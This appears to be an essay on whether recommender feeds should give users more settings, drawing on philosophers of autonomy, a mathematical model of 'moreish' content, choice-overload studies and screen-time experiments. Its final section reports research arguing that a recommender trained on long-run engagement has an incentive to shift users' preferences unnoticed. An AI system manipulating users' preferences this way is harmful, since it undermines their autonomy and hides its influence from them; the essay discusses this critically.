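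Liberal philosophers have several reasons for thinking that choice is valuable in this open-ended way. One is that people change, often by more than they expect, as the psychologists Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson found in 2013. A recommender can detect these changes only through behaviour. Someone who starts watching gardening videos will soon see more of them, but users may know that they have changed well before their behaviour shows it. A runner who has wrecked her knee knows that day that she is finished with the sport, but her viewing history still contains six years of running videos. She may even keep watching them, unhappily, so she needs a way to tell the system that she has stopped running.

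Options also let people find out what is available before they settle. In a feed, trying another ranking can take one swipe, and so can going back. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) cites a study of the film site MovieLens in which users tried several recommendation algorithms before settling on one. Exploring individual items is riskier because the system may treat curiosity as interest. Someone who watches one flat-earth video out of curiosity may be shown ten more. Letting users mark a view as mere curiosity would reduce this risk.

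John Stuart Mill valued "experiments in living", in which people try different ways of life and others learn from the results. A feed setting is a smaller choice than a way of life, and other people can learn only from experiments they can see. Personalised feeds are mostly private, so if a colleague has found an arrangement that keeps her well informed and still lets her get to sleep by eleven, Ruth may never hear of it. Bluesky's custom feeds and the public "Dear Algo" requests on Threads are easier to learn from because other users can copy them.

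Visibility matters for self-expression too, which T. M. Scanlon has given as a reason to value choice. Someone who designs a public feed about moths shows other people something about herself. Others can't see how she sets a private slider, though setting it may still help her work out what she cares about.

People also differ, so a single arrangement won't suit everyone. Recommenders already show each user a different feed, but this personalisation mostly varies the items, while the company still decides what the ranking is for. One user wants the important news in ten minutes and another wants company through a night shift, and a ranking optimised for time in the app serves the second much better. In the study by Kim and colleagues, participants who curated a feed for an invented person balanced accuracy and diversity against entertainment, and considered that person's social circumstances.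 The argument from human differences applies to feeds if users can change the ranking's goal as well as the topics.

The argument that fits feeds best, in my reading of these sources' premises, comes from Robert Nozick.

Nozick denied that there is always one correct ranking of valuable things, or "one fixed desirable schedule of tradeoffs among them". Where no such ranking exists, people express their individuality in the mix they choose. Wall adopts Nozick's term for this situation, "creative pluralism", and treats choosing among such goods as one way of being autonomous.

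The weights in a ranking formula set fixed trade-offs between different kinds of content. If there is no correct way to weigh a friend's news against a report from a war or a good song, then reason alone can't settle what the weights should be, and whoever sets them is making a choice. When the company sets them, the mix reflects the company's priorities. Nozick's premise doesn't hold for everything in a feed, since hardly anyone would find it difficult to rank friendship above scams. It also doesn't support offering a choice between two nearly identical feeds.

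*Choice* (1992), an article on the politics of markets and consumer choice, argues that increasing choice has little intrinsic value, and that choosing is valuable in itself only because it helps people discover their own preferences. On this view, a new setting is worth having if it makes Ruth think about what she wants from her evenings.

Brown worries that control could hinder this kind of discovery. He describes the BBC journalist Ellie House, who realised that she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines and Spotify offered her a "sapphic" playlist. She would probably not have seen these recommendations if the services had shown her only what she requested. Brown suggests controls that show users which groups their behaviour resembles and let them choose whether to see more of what those groups like. Users could then learn from the system's inferences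 and still overrule them.

### What clicks leave out

The arguments so far would also apply to a library or a television schedule. Another reason for offering options is specific to recommenders, which learn mainly from behaviour that can look the same whether a user enjoys a video or loathes it. Brown traces this point to Sen, who argued in the 1970s that finding out what people prefer takes introspection and discussion as well as observing their behaviour.

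According to *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026), behavioural signals disproportionately reflect fast, emotional reactions, especially where the signals are abundant. Collecting more clicks may not help, because an estimate from a larger sample with the same bias is more precise but still wrong.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, built a mathematical model of the problem. They compare a platform to the host of a party where a guest absent-mindedly eats a bowl of chips. The host, who wants only to please, concludes that the guest loves chips and refills the bowl, when the guest may have been hoping that someone would take it away.

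In the model, each user has an impulsive side and a reflective side. While the reflective side is still interested, each item is worth *v* on average and costs *W*, the value of whatever else the user could have done with the time. After each item there is a probability *q* that the reflective side wants to continue. Once it has had enough, the user would like to leave, but each item has a probability *p* of triggering an impulse to see the next one. Kleinberg and colleagues call this quality "moreishness". The extra items are worth nothing to the reflective side and still cost *W* each. The averages for a session are therefore:

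Items watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In both formulas, the first term covers the period when the user wants to be there and the second covers the period when she would rather have left. Suppose Ruth could have either a feed of calm explainers or a feed of angry clips, with these invented values:

| | Explainers | Clips |
|---|---|---|
| Value of an item she wants (*v*) | 2 | 2 |
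| Cost of her time per item (*W*) | 1 | 1 |
| Chance she still wants more (*q*) | 0.875 | 0.8 |
| Chance an item pulls her on (*p*) | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Items she wanted to watch | 8 | 5 |
| Items she watched after that | 1 | 4 |
| Total items watched | 9 | 9 |
| Net benefit to her | 7 | 1 |

The company records nine items in each case, although the explainers do Ruth seven times as much good. If the company makes the clips slightly more moreish, raising *p* from 0.8 to about 0.83, her sessions lengthen to ten items and her net benefit falls to zero. If *p* rises any further, she stops opening the app, so the company would see engagement rise steadily until she suddenly quit.

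Better motives would not solve this problem. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform wants to make users happy, and they point out that an altruistic outsider who re-ranked the feed with a browser extension would face the same difficulty if the extension used only behavioural data. It would help a great deal to ask Ruth how many items she had wanted to watch. She would say eight for the explainers and five for the clips.

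The model also gives a reason to make a control optional rather than impose it on everyone. Kleinberg and colleagues treat a suggested break as an item with little value and little pull. Suppose one item in five, on average, is a break that takes as long as a video, has no value in itself and doesn't change the user's interest. Ruth's net benefit with the clips rises from 1 to almost 2, but with the explainers it falls from 7 to about 5.3, because the breaks mostly interrupt something she wants to be doing. A company that looks only at session length can't tell which users would gain, but the users may well know. If more and more people switch breaks on as engagement rises, the company has reason to suspect that the extra engagement is doing them no good.

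All this depends on what is in the feed. In the model, if nothing in the feed is very moreish and the items are of similar value, maximising engagement comes close to maximising the user's benefit, and clicks are a decent guide to that benefit. The model also treats the reflective side's preferences as the user's real ones. This is close to the hierarchical account of autonomy, so anyone who doubts that account can also doubt the model's measure of benefit.

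A platform can put explicit information directly into its ranking formula. *CTRL-Rec* (2025) describes a system that adds to each item's usual score a weighted prediction of how well the item satisfies a request the user has written. In the earlier example, the provocative post about a local election scored 2.65 and the calm explainer 2.35. Suppose the user asks for fewer arguments, and the system predicts a fit of 0.1 for the provocative post and 0.9 for the explainer. The explainer moves ahead once the weight on the request exceeds 0.375. Below that weight, the order of the two posts stays the same despite her request. *CTRL-Rec* suggests that the platform, or potentially the user, could set the weight.

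Some evidence suggests that the content people say they want differs from what they click on. Kim and colleagues interviewed 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but engaged with low-quality posts. When these participants curated a feed for an invented person, they found it more satisfying than one built to maximise engagement, and its sources were more reliable. The researchers excluded people whose behaviour matched their stated preferences, so we can't estimate from this study how common the gap is. People may also choose higher-quality content for an imaginary reader than they would for themselves.

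Stated preferences are also incomplete. In an audit of a news recommender, *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compared the interests that 698 users had listed with the articles they clicked on. The list included the user's most-clicked category 77 per cent of the time. But on average, only about 23 per cent of the categories that appeared on a user's list or among their top categories by clicks appeared in both. This doesn't establish whether the lists or the clicks are closer to what the users endorse. Some clicks on unlisted categories were probably impulsive, while others may have been on good articles about subjects that nobody thinks to list.

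Users may also be unable to say what they want. *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026) points out that most controls are designed for people who know what to adjust, when users may know only that something feels off. And a system needs a way to combine requests with clicks. The team behind the news recommender POPROX reported in *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) that it could find no research papers on news recommendation that used readers' declared interests as a signal. The team let subscribers edit their interests anyway, but found it hard to decide how much weight to give those interests relative to behaviour.

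These difficulties weaken the argument but don't defeat it. An explicit request can be an incomplete account of what someone wants, as long as it adds something that the clicks leave out. In Ruth's case, a single sentence would do so.

### Necessary, helpful or always better

Even if autonomy requires options, it doesn't follow that each new option makes a person more autonomous, just as people need water to live but don't necessarily benefit from every further glass. People arguing about options can mistake the first claim for the second.

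The example of the man in the pit supports the claim that autonomy requires options, since a life without meaningful choices isn't autonomous. But it has no bearing on whether someone with plenty of choices needs another. Most users can leave an app, so the example doesn't establish that every feed must have settings.

A weaker claim is that additional options contribute to autonomy even for people who already have enough. Wall imagines a man called Henry who has an adequate range of options but could have one more that would interest him. If we care about Henry's autonomy, we have some reason to provide it, though the burden on other people may outweigh that reason. The legal scholar Diab takes a similar view of feeds in *The Case for Mandating Finer-Grained Control Over Social Media Algorithms* (2024). Several laws and bills would let users choose between profiled and non-profiled feeds,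 and Diab thinks users should also have finer control over the ranking or a choice of outside algorithms. The arguments from Nozick and from explicit information support this claim well, provided the new option lets users express a trade-off or a wish that they couldn't express before.

The claim that each further option adds to autonomy is much harder to defend. Hurka's argument comes closest to supporting it, but only for alternatives the user knows about. Carter's argument doesn't support it, because choice can be valuable in general even if some options are useless or harmful. Wall rejects the claim and says that more choice is only sometimes better.

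Kleinberg and colleagues show how an extra option could do harm when the options are items to watch. They extend their model to a page of several videos, any of which may trigger an impulse. If each thumbnail has a 20 per cent chance of triggering one, the chance that at least one does is 67 per cent with five thumbnails and 89 per cent with ten. More videos also give the user's reflective side a better selection, so the best number for the user is rarely one, but it tends to be lower than the number that maximises engagement.

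Settings and thumbnails are different kinds of options. Ten more settings might take Ruth time and effort, and psychologists have studied whether large menus overwhelm people, but adjusting settings is unlikely to keep her up until half past eleven. A setting that cut the number of thumbnails from ten to five would remove five distractions, though she would have one more decision to make.

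## The case that more options add little or do harm

A setting that works is worth one more decision, but settings pages grow. Gerald Dworkin argued in 1982 that extra options can leave a person worse off, in an article he later reprinted in a book on autonomy as *Is more choice better than less?* (1988). His argument challenges the usual defence of each added setting, which is that anyone who doesn't want it can ignore it. Standard microeconomics assumes that extra options never leave people worse off, as Green points out in *Dworkin on Choice*, a set of teaching notes on the article.

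### What it costs to have a choice

Deciding takes time and effort, and Dworkin counts both against an added option. Ten on/off switches allow 1,024 different feeds, and Ruth would need almost three years to try each for one evening. She could test the switches one at a time, but that works only if each has the same effect however the others are set. "Less politics" and "more local news", for example, conflict over stories about council meetings. Ignoring the settings page takes much less time and effort, but still some, because she can't know that nothing on it would help her until she has looked.

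Options also bring responsibility. Dworkin's examples include prenatal testing. Once doctors could detect Down's syndrome in a fetus and the law allowed abortion, having a child with the condition became much more of a decision for parents. Green explains that people find this decision terrifying because they have to weigh the suffering of the child and the family against the value of life in general and their own picture of themselves. A student in Green's class added that if people can hold the parents responsible, society can more easily disown its share of the responsibility.

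The stakes are far lower with a feed, but responsibility shifts in the same way. While the app has no setting for political clips, Ruth's sister can blame the app for how Ruth spends her evenings. Once the app adds a "less politics" button, her sister can blame Ruth, and the company can tell a regulator that users who dislike the clips have a remedy. This makes Ruth less comfortable but may not make her less autonomous, because being responsible for how she spends her evenings is part of deciding how to spend them. But if the button doesn't work, or she can't find it, she takes the blame without gaining any control.

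Having an option also lets other people press you to use it. Parents with a worrying test result, for example, may face pressure from both sides. Or suppose an app let users publish the list of topics it has inferred they like. Ruth would never publish hers, but the head teacher at her school could ask to see it, and refusing would look like an admission. Green (2012), in *Dworkin on choice*, mentions cases like this, in which control over information about yourself might be bad for you. Threads reduced such pressure by adding private requests to its public ones.

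An option you decline can still affect you if other people have it. The political philosopher John Rawls proposed that each person should have the most extensive basic liberty compatible with the same liberty for others. Some people would prefer less liberty than that, and Rawls answered that they needn't use the extra. Dworkin replied that this misses the objection, since people may mind what others do with their extra liberty. Suppose a network gives every user a switch that hides posts from strangers. A potter who sells through the network and never touches the switch will still lose customers when other people turn it on.

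Economists have found a similar effect for whole platforms. The policy brief *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes work by Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues on why people stay on social media. Users appear to benefit when researchers consider each person in isolation, but the total becomes negative once they count the effect on people who stay off. Some users would prefer that the platform didn't exist, but they stay because they would miss out if they left alone. They are free to decline the option, but they would still be worse off than if nobody had it.

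Dworkin argued only that more choice is not always better, and these cases are enough to show it. How often more choice is worse depends on how much deciding, blame and pressure each option brings.

### Temptation, locks and quality

Steven Wall defends options as a condition of autonomy, but in *Autonomy and Options* he rejects the maxim "more is better". He argues that even if the number and variety of a person's options could be combined into a single score, which he calls robustness, the set with the highest score may not be the best one for the person's autonomy.

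One reason more options can do harm is that some are "enticing", meaning that people who have them tend to take them. Wall's extreme case is the song of the Sirens, which no sailor could resist. Weaker temptations can also lead people to do things they had decided against. Suppose Ruth has switched to a view that shows only accounts she follows, and the app adds a tab called "Heated debates" next to it. She now has more options, and more varied ones, but she knows in the morning that she will open the tab that night.

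Wall doesn't want to shield people from every temptation, because they also need to encounter things that might change their plans. If a tab of woodworking videos drew Ruth away from bookkeeping, she might be finding out what she would rather do. He offers no formula for telling a temptation from a discovery like this, but he gives weight to what a person thinks of an option before it starts to tempt her. Ruth can judge that much better than the company can, which is a stronger reason to let her remove the tab herself than to remove it for everyone.

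People also have reason to restrict their own future options. Someone who marries gives up some possibilities, but binding commitments like marriage are an important way of leading a life on one's own terms. If autonomy required having as many options as possible at every moment, these commitments would damage it. A settings page could allow a similar commitment by letting users lock their choices. Ruth could ask for less politics and lock that setting until her bookkeeping exam, so that she couldn't undo at night what she decided that morning.

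Wall's view also limits how far a lock should go. For Wall, an autonomous life requires a person to keep making her own decisions, and it is not enough that she once chose the life freely. A lock that ends in June easily fits this view, but a permanent one covering all of Ruth's news would be much harder to defend, however carefully she had thought about it.

Wall's other reason is that the quality of an option set is different from its size. Quality depends on how well the options suit the person's outlook and how valuable they really are. Even valuable options do nothing for her autonomy if none of them engages her. A settings page with three ready-made feeds, one of them calm political reporting, is better for Ruth than a page with forty sliders for topics she has no opinion about, even though the sliders offer far more combinations. Wall argues that once people have plenty of good options,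 adding worthless ones doesn't raise the quality of the set. Worthless options can also lower it, for example by pushing the one control Ruth needs down to thirty-eighth on the list.

### A proof against the intrinsic value of choice

Wall treats autonomy as good for a person in itself, and options as a condition of it. Gustafsson (2020), in *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*, argues that freedom of choice is not valuable for its own sake at all, though it is often useful. The argument is a proof that several plausible conditions on this value contradict each other. Gustafsson's main example is insurance, which a person can buy, skip or get for free, but the proof works just as well with three feeds:

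- x shows relevant posts but tracks what the user does.
- y does not track the user, but its posts are less relevant.
- z is as relevant as x and as private as y, perhaps because all the ranking happens on the user's phone.

Suppose three feeds, x, y and z, differ only in relevance and privacy. Feed x is more relevant than y but less private. Reasonable people weigh relevance against privacy differently, so it is rational to prefer either one. But z is as relevant as x and as private as y, so anyone who cares about both relevance and privacy has to prefer z.

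An option set contains all the alternatives from which a person will end up with exactly one. Curly brackets mark a set, so {x, y} is a choice between two feeds, while {x} means that the user gets x whether she likes it or not. In what follows, one set is "better" than another only if it offers intrinsically better freedom of choice. Gustafsson argues that if such value exists, it should meet five conditions:

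1. Rational diversity: if it is rational to prefer x to y and rational to prefer y to x, then {x, y} is better than {x}.
2. Dominated options: a larger set is not better than a smaller one if the smaller one already contains something that every rational person prefers to everything the larger one adds.
3. Harmless expansion: if a set gains options and loses none, it is at least as good as before.
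4. No-choice parity: if two sets have only one option each, neither is better than the other, because neither offers any choice.
5. Transitivity: if one set is at least as good as a second, and the second is at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third.

The contradiction takes seven steps.

| Step | Claim | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | {x, y, z} is at least as good as {z} | Harmless expansion |
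| 2 | {x, y, z} is not better than {z} | Dominated options, since z beats both x and y |
| 3 | {z} and {x, y, z} are equally good | Steps 1 and 2 |
| 4 | {x, y, z} is at least as good as {x, y} | Harmless expansion |
| 5 | {x, y} is better than {x} | Rational diversity |
| 6 | {z} is better than {x} | Steps 3, 4 and 5, with transitivity |
| 7 | {z} is not better than {x} | No-choice parity |

Step 6 needs more explanation. By transitivity, {z} is at least as good as {x, y}, which is better than {x}. If {x} were as good as {z}, it would also be at least as good as {x, y}, which step 5 rules out. So {z} must be strictly better than {x}, which contradicts step 7.

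At least one of the conditions must be rejected, and Gustafsson rejects rational diversity. It is the only condition that requires some set to have more of this value than another, so without it every set could have none.

Thomas Hurka, who values options partly because people can turn them down, would give up the condition on dominated options instead. Gustafsson replies with the case of an employee whose boss lets her choose any lower salary she likes. She has many more options to refuse, but it is hard to believe she has gained anything worth having for its own sake.

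Gustafsson also defends the condition in two stages, which can be illustrated with feeds. Suppose a user has only z, and a company adds two feeds that differ from it only in the shade of the "like" button. Nobody has any reason to care about the difference, so the additions are worth nothing. Suppose the company then makes the additions worse, by putting tracking into one and less relevant posts into the other. Making options worse can't make the choice among them more valuable, so the resulting set of x, y and z is no better than z alone. I find this convincing for feeds, since a company surely can't respect its users more by offering a second copy of its feed with extra tracking.

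Another possible reply is to give up harmless expansion. A user choosing between only x and y has a real decision to make. Adding z makes that decision trivial, so perhaps her choice loses some of its value. Gustafsson answers by supposing that z is only very slightly better than whichever of x and y she prefers. If adding z destroyed something of great value, that tiny improvement could not make up for it, and she would be worse off overall for getting another good option, which liberals, at least, should find strange.

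Peter Jones and Robert Sugden, who published a similar theorem in 1982, think the paradox arises because each condition seems true when readers switch between two meanings of "the value of choice". It can mean that a set of options is able to satisfy many different reasonable preferences, or that the set requires the person to make a significant choice. Under the first meaning, parity looks false, because z alone suits both people who want relevance and people who want privacy, while x alone suits only one group. Under the second, harmless expansion looks false, because adding z ends the need for a significant choice.

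Gustafsson objects that the contradiction returns once we combine the two kinds of value into an overall value of choice. This objection is weaker than it looks. If one part of the overall value violates parity and the other violates harmless expansion, the whole may violate both, so anyone who accepts both parts has a principled reason to reject at least one of the five conditions. The theorem therefore doesn't settle the matter, but it does require anyone who says that choice is valuable in itself to explain which kind of value they mean.

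The example also assumes that users want relevance. Ruth might rationally prefer y to z, because duller posts would let her go to bed. The proof against the five conditions still holds, since it needs only one case in which z is clearly best, but a designer can't assume that one feed dominates another just because it scores higher on two measures.

If Gustafsson is right, much of the case for options still holds. A choice of feeds can still suit different people, allow for changes in taste and give the system information that clicks don't. But an option that does none of these things isn't worth adding for its own sake. If every user could have z and could be sure that it worked as described, withdrawing x and y would leave them no worse off. In practice, users often can't check a company's privacy promises, which is a good reason to keep y.

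### Do long menus overwhelm people?

If the value of an option depends on its effects, adding options could do harm by making people choose worse or not at all. Psychologists call this choice overload. The best-known evidence comes from an experiment that Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper published in 2000. They set up a tasting table in an upscale Californian grocery store, sometimes with 24 exotic jams and sometimes with six, and gave everyone who approached a coupon for a dollar off. According to *On the advantages and disadvantages of choice*, a review of this research, 60 per cent of passers-by stopped at the large display and 40 per cent at the small one. But only 3 per cent of those who stopped at the large display bought any jam, compared with 30 per cent at the small one. That is about two buyers per hundred passers-by with 24 jams and twelve with six.

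The result has not held up well as a general rule. For a thesis, *The Effect of Having Too Much Choice*, Benjamin Scheibehenne tried to reproduce large effects of this kind in three replications with 850 participants in total, and found none. In 2010 Scheibehenne, Rainer Greifeneder and Peter Todd combined the results of 50 experiments. The average effect was almost zero, but the results varied widely. In some experiments more options made people less likely to choose or less satisfied, while in others they helped.

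In a further meta-analysis in 2015, Alexander Chernev, Ulf Böckenholt and Joseph Goodman identified four things that affect whether overload occurs: how difficult the task is, how complex the set of options is, how uncertain people are about what they want, and what they are trying to do. A set is harder to choose from, for example, if each option has many attributes or no option is clearly best.

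A typical settings page meets most of the conditions that make choice overload more likely. The labels are unfamiliar, no arrangement is obviously best, and users often can't say what they want. They also opened the app to look at posts, not to configure it. Overload is therefore more likely with settings than with jam, since most shoppers know which flavours they like. But this is an inference from shopping experiments, and a user who leaves a settings page still has a feed, while a shopper who leaves a jam display has no jam.

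*When You Choose but Not Lose* reports an experiment in which people were offered a washing machine with up to 14 settings. One group of 66 circled the settings they wanted and chose 7.7 on average. Another group of 66 crossed out the settings they didn't want and kept 11.2. The groups liked their machines equally well, so the extra three or four settings brought no measurable benefit. People do not automatically want every setting, and how many they want depends heavily on how they are asked. Companies that survey users about how much control they want should expect the same problem.

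Liberal defenders of choice reply that an average effect of zero doesn't justify offering people fewer options. They also point out that most overload experiments cover only one occasion. The psychologist Barry Schwartz, who popularised the "paradox of choice", complained about the effort of buying jeans in a shop with too many styles, but someone who finds the right style can buy it again for years. Similarly, if Ruth spent ten minutes on her settings and avoided two minutes of unwanted clips an evening, she would recover the time in five evenings.

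This reply holds only if the setting lasts. If her request expires after three days, as a "Dear Algo" request does, she recovers only six of the ten minutes before she has to make it again. Repeating the request may be quicker, but the expiry still reduces the benefit that was supposed to justify the effort.

The defenders add that a badly arranged menu is a reason to arrange it better. Amazon sells tens of millions of products, and customers cope because they can search and sort them. A service can also let people choose from a smaller selection, as a decorator does by bringing a client ten sofas. A user could pick a feed set up by someone she trusts and never see the forty sliders behind it. These measures address overload well, but they don't answer Dworkin's points about blame and pressure, and they don't help someone who finds one particular option too tempting.

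### Paying to have fewer options

The evidence on temptation comes from the experiment Brown cites, in which most participants chose to limit their own screen time. For *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited about 2,000 American adults through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. In 2020 the participants installed an app that recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers randomly assigned two treatments, one to measure habit and the other self-control.

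To measure habit, researchers paid some people $2.50 for each hour they cut from their app use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39 per cent. Cutting back also made it easier to keep using the apps less. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, this group still spent 19 minutes a day less on them than the control group, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that.

In an experiment on self-control, some participants could set a daily time limit for each app. Changes took effect the next day, so participants could not raise a limit for immediate use, although some versions allowed an extension. On average, participants were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks. People willing to pay for it wanted to restrict their own later choices, which they would have no reason to do if more options were always better.

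Using an economic model fitted to these results, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems account for 48 minutes a day, or 31 per cent of use. This is more than the 22 minutes a day that the limits saved, because habit makes the problem build up over time. They report in their policy brief that the figure varied widely between people. It was under ten minutes a day for 22 per cent of participants and over a hundred for 13 per cent. About 42 per cent did not want to change the time they spent on their phones. An optional limit would therefore be available to those who want it without restricting the many people who don't need it, as a compulsory one would.

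The design of the limit matters too. A limit that people can override immediately restrains them very little, but they may come to regret a rigid limit and abandon it. In the experiment, some participants could extend a limit immediately, others had to wait two, five or 20 minutes, and others could not extend it at all. The delay is based on the idea that people feel less temptation when deciding about the near future than about the present. If Ruth has to wait five minutes for more clips, she is more likely to choose as she would have chosen that morning. The built-in tools on most phones let people override a limit immediately, so an "ignore limit" button can cancel the limit's benefit.

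The limits may have worked better in this study than they would in an ordinary app. The participants were volunteers, and the surveys led them step by step through setting limits that matched their ideal use. Allcott and colleagues expect that simply offering the feature would have had less effect. The study also took place early in the pandemic, when people used their phones more, although the effect stayed fairly steady as conditions changed. The limits brought people's use closer to their intentions, which is the more relevant result for autonomy, but the improvement in overall wellbeing was too small to distinguish from zero.

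The participants were limiting their time, and nobody has shown here that locking a ranking would work as well. A lock on "less politics" would still let Ruth watch as many other videos as she liked, and some of those might be just as hard to stop watching.

### Which additions do harm

These arguments apply most clearly to options that let people undo their own decisions on impulse. A "15 more minutes" button gives Ruth an extra option in the evening but weakens the one she valued in the morning. If the button worked only after a short delay, she could still use it on a night when she needs to reach somebody.

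A setting is also hard to justify when nobody would sensibly leave it in the worse position. Suppose an app has a switch marked "hide scam advertisements". The company should just remove the scams, because no reasonable user wants to see them, and a user who misses the switch and loses money will be told that she could have turned it on.

Options that others can see someone using need more caution than private ones, because an employer or a relative can demand that the person use them. Near-copies of an existing feed add almost nothing and make useful alternatives harder to find. A feature that changes what everyone else sees, such as a switch that hides strangers' posts, may harm people who never use it, so letting them decline it doesn't solve the problem.

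A box in which Ruth can type "less politics" has few of these faults. She makes one decision about something she already cares about, and nobody else needs to know. If the request stays in effect and she can lock it until her exam, she will also be much less tempted to change it back at ten o'clock.

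## The objection that the system shapes the preferences users choose by

When Ruth types "less politics", she asks for the opposite of what her feed has been showing her. Her neighbour might ask for more of the same. Suppose that two years ago the neighbour used the app mainly for recipes and rarely thought about politics. The system showed a few clips of politicians shouting, the neighbour watched them, and more followed. Now the neighbour types "more debates, fewer recipes" in the settings. The request works, it stays in effect, and nobody else can see it. But the neighbour wants more debates partly because of what the system recommended over those two years.

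Critics who think this undermines the value of options can argue as follows:

1. Choosing a setting supports a user's autonomy only if the choice expresses preferences that are the user's own.
2. The system's past selections helped to form the preferences that users choose by, and the users did not notice.
3. Preferences formed in this way may not be the user's own.
4. So the choice of a setting may express the system's influence, and in that case it does little for the user's autonomy.

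Whether the system forms preferences is an empirical question. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) argue in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that a recommender trained to maximise results over a long period has an incentive to shift users' preferences so that they are easier to satisfy. The company's data might not reveal this, because a system that gives someone a taste for debates and then shows them debates will seem to have predicted the taste correctly. The philosophers Khosrowi and Beck question whether recommenders work with genuine information about the preferences that matter for people's welfare.

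The premise about expression is slightly too strong, because choosing can also help people form preferences. Brown points out that people form some preferences only when somebody asks about them. His unhappy lawyer might first want to paint when a colleague asks whether she had always seen herself in law. If the company put the question "What do you want from your evenings?" on a settings page, it could help the neighbour form a preference in the same way, which would be worth something even if the neighbour's existing preferences were suspect. But the company chooses the question, and if it asked "Which debates do you enjoy most?", the neighbour would probably start thinking about debates.

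### The menu and second-order desires

The company also decides which options users are offered. Instagram's topic panel, for instance, starts with a list of interests that the system has inferred from the user's behaviour. A user whose list contains "party politics", "celebrity arguments" and "street interviews" may delete one and keep two without ever considering a feed that stops after twenty minutes. Letting users type requests reduces this problem, but they can only request what they can think of, and what they have been watching affects what comes to mind.

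Perhaps the company could avoid the difficulty by asking users about their second-order desires. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) similarly proposes that recommenders learn users' meta-preferences, which are preferences about which preferences to have or how they may change. The paper argues against preventing all changes in users' preferences, because users often consent to such changes, as when someone asks a music service to broaden their taste.

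But a feed can influence these as well. Graff describes how this might happen to Alice, whose feed keeps drawing her away from her French. After enough failed evenings, she may start to question her decision to learn it, and eventually stop thinking of herself as curious about languages. If the app then asked what sort of person she would like to be, she might not mention French.

In another of Brown's examples, Farah, a progressive Muslim from a conservative family, sees a lot of posts aimed at conservative Muslim women. She concludes that she must behave like a conservative, so she tries harder to surround herself with progressive friends and sees less of her relatives. But the system may have picked those posts because she lives in Whitechapel, a London neighbourhood with a large Muslim population. In that case, a false belief about herself has strengthened one of her second-order desires,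 and a survey of what she really wants would record that strengthened desire as her considered view.

Asking users about their deeper wishes doesn't guarantee answers free of the system's influence. It is still better than relying on clicks alone, because the system can influence clicks too, and they carry less information.

### The fox and the grapes

The objection draws on an older debate about utilitarianism, which judges actions and policies by how much welfare they produce. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster asked why the satisfaction of wants should be the criterion of justice when wants may be "shaped by a process that preempts the choice". His example is the fox in the fable, who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. If only satisfied wants matter, the fox loses nothing by going without the grapes, since he doesn't want them. But he stopped wanting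 them only because he was convinced that he couldn't have them. Elster called such preferences adaptive. A company faces the same difficulty if it defends leaving out an option on the grounds that few users ask for it.

Elster contrasted the fox with people who deliberately plan their own character. Someone who can no longer afford restaurants, for example, might set out to become a keen cook. She and the fox both end up wanting what they can have. But Elster thought that planners like her typically raise their opinion of what is available, while the fox lowers his opinion of what is unavailable, perhaps by more than he needs to. More importantly, she knows what she is doing, whereas the fox's preference changes without his noticing.

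The fox may be no worse off for changing his preference. Elster's chapter opens with La Fontaine's version of the fable, which La Fontaine ends by asking whether this wasn't better than complaining. The fox is probably happier than one who stands under the vine all afternoon. His new preference could therefore be flawed even if it doesn't make him unhappy.

Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, argues that Elster never found a satisfactory way to distinguish the fox from the planner. Elster called the fox's change "purely causal", but planning has causes too. The fox's change is unconscious, but so is getting hungry, which doesn't threaten autonomy. Elster also suggested that meta-preferences guide the planner while drives move the fox. Colburn replies with Marilyn Friedman's example of a woman brought up to obey her husband. She strongly wants not to wash the dishes, but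 she also has a higher-order desire not to have such disobedient desires. If the higher-order desire wins, it is hard to see how she becomes more autonomous, because she may have acquired that desire by adapting to a society that gave independent women few options.

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum used adaptive preferences to make a different objection, which Breakey's *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* distinguishes from Elster's charge that such preferences are not autonomous. *Adaptive Preference Formation & Autonomy*, a philosophy thesis by Karavolas (2017), describes their main concern as the danger of judging people's welfare by what they say about it. Sen cited a 1944 survey by a public health institute in Calcutta in which 45.5 per cent of widowers described their health as "ill" or "indifferent", compared with 2.5 per cent of widows,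 even though the widows were among the worst-off people in society and lacked basic nutrition. Nussbaum wrote about Vasanti, who stayed with an abusive husband because she thought abuse was part of a woman's lot, and Jayamma, who accepted lower pay for heavier work at a brick kiln. Nussbaum concluded that welfare should be judged partly by what people are able to do and be, such as being in good health and having some control over their surroundings.

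According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nussbaum attributes preferences like these women's to lifelong habituation, so unlike the fox, they may have had no earlier wish to give up. Karavolas doubts that the widows even had an adaptive preference, since they were mistaken about how ill they were rather than preferring illness to health. The same distinction applies to feeds. A screen-time report can correct the neighbour's mistaken belief that the clips take up half an hour a night, but it won't change much if the neighbour knows that they take up ninety minutes and has come to want that.

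Vasanti's situation was far more serious than the neighbour's. Her preference kept her in danger, and she had only poor alternatives. The neighbour can close the app and go to bed, so the comparison may make the objection to feeds seem stronger than it is.

### Influence that has to stay hidden

Colburn's own explanation of what is wrong with the fox's preference starts by defining autonomy as deciding for oneself what is valuable and living by that decision. To decide for herself, a person must be disposed to endorse her values if she reflects on them, and the reflection must be independent. Colburn argues that covert influence destroys this independence. An influence is covert when it explains why someone has a preference but could not explain it if they knew about the influence.

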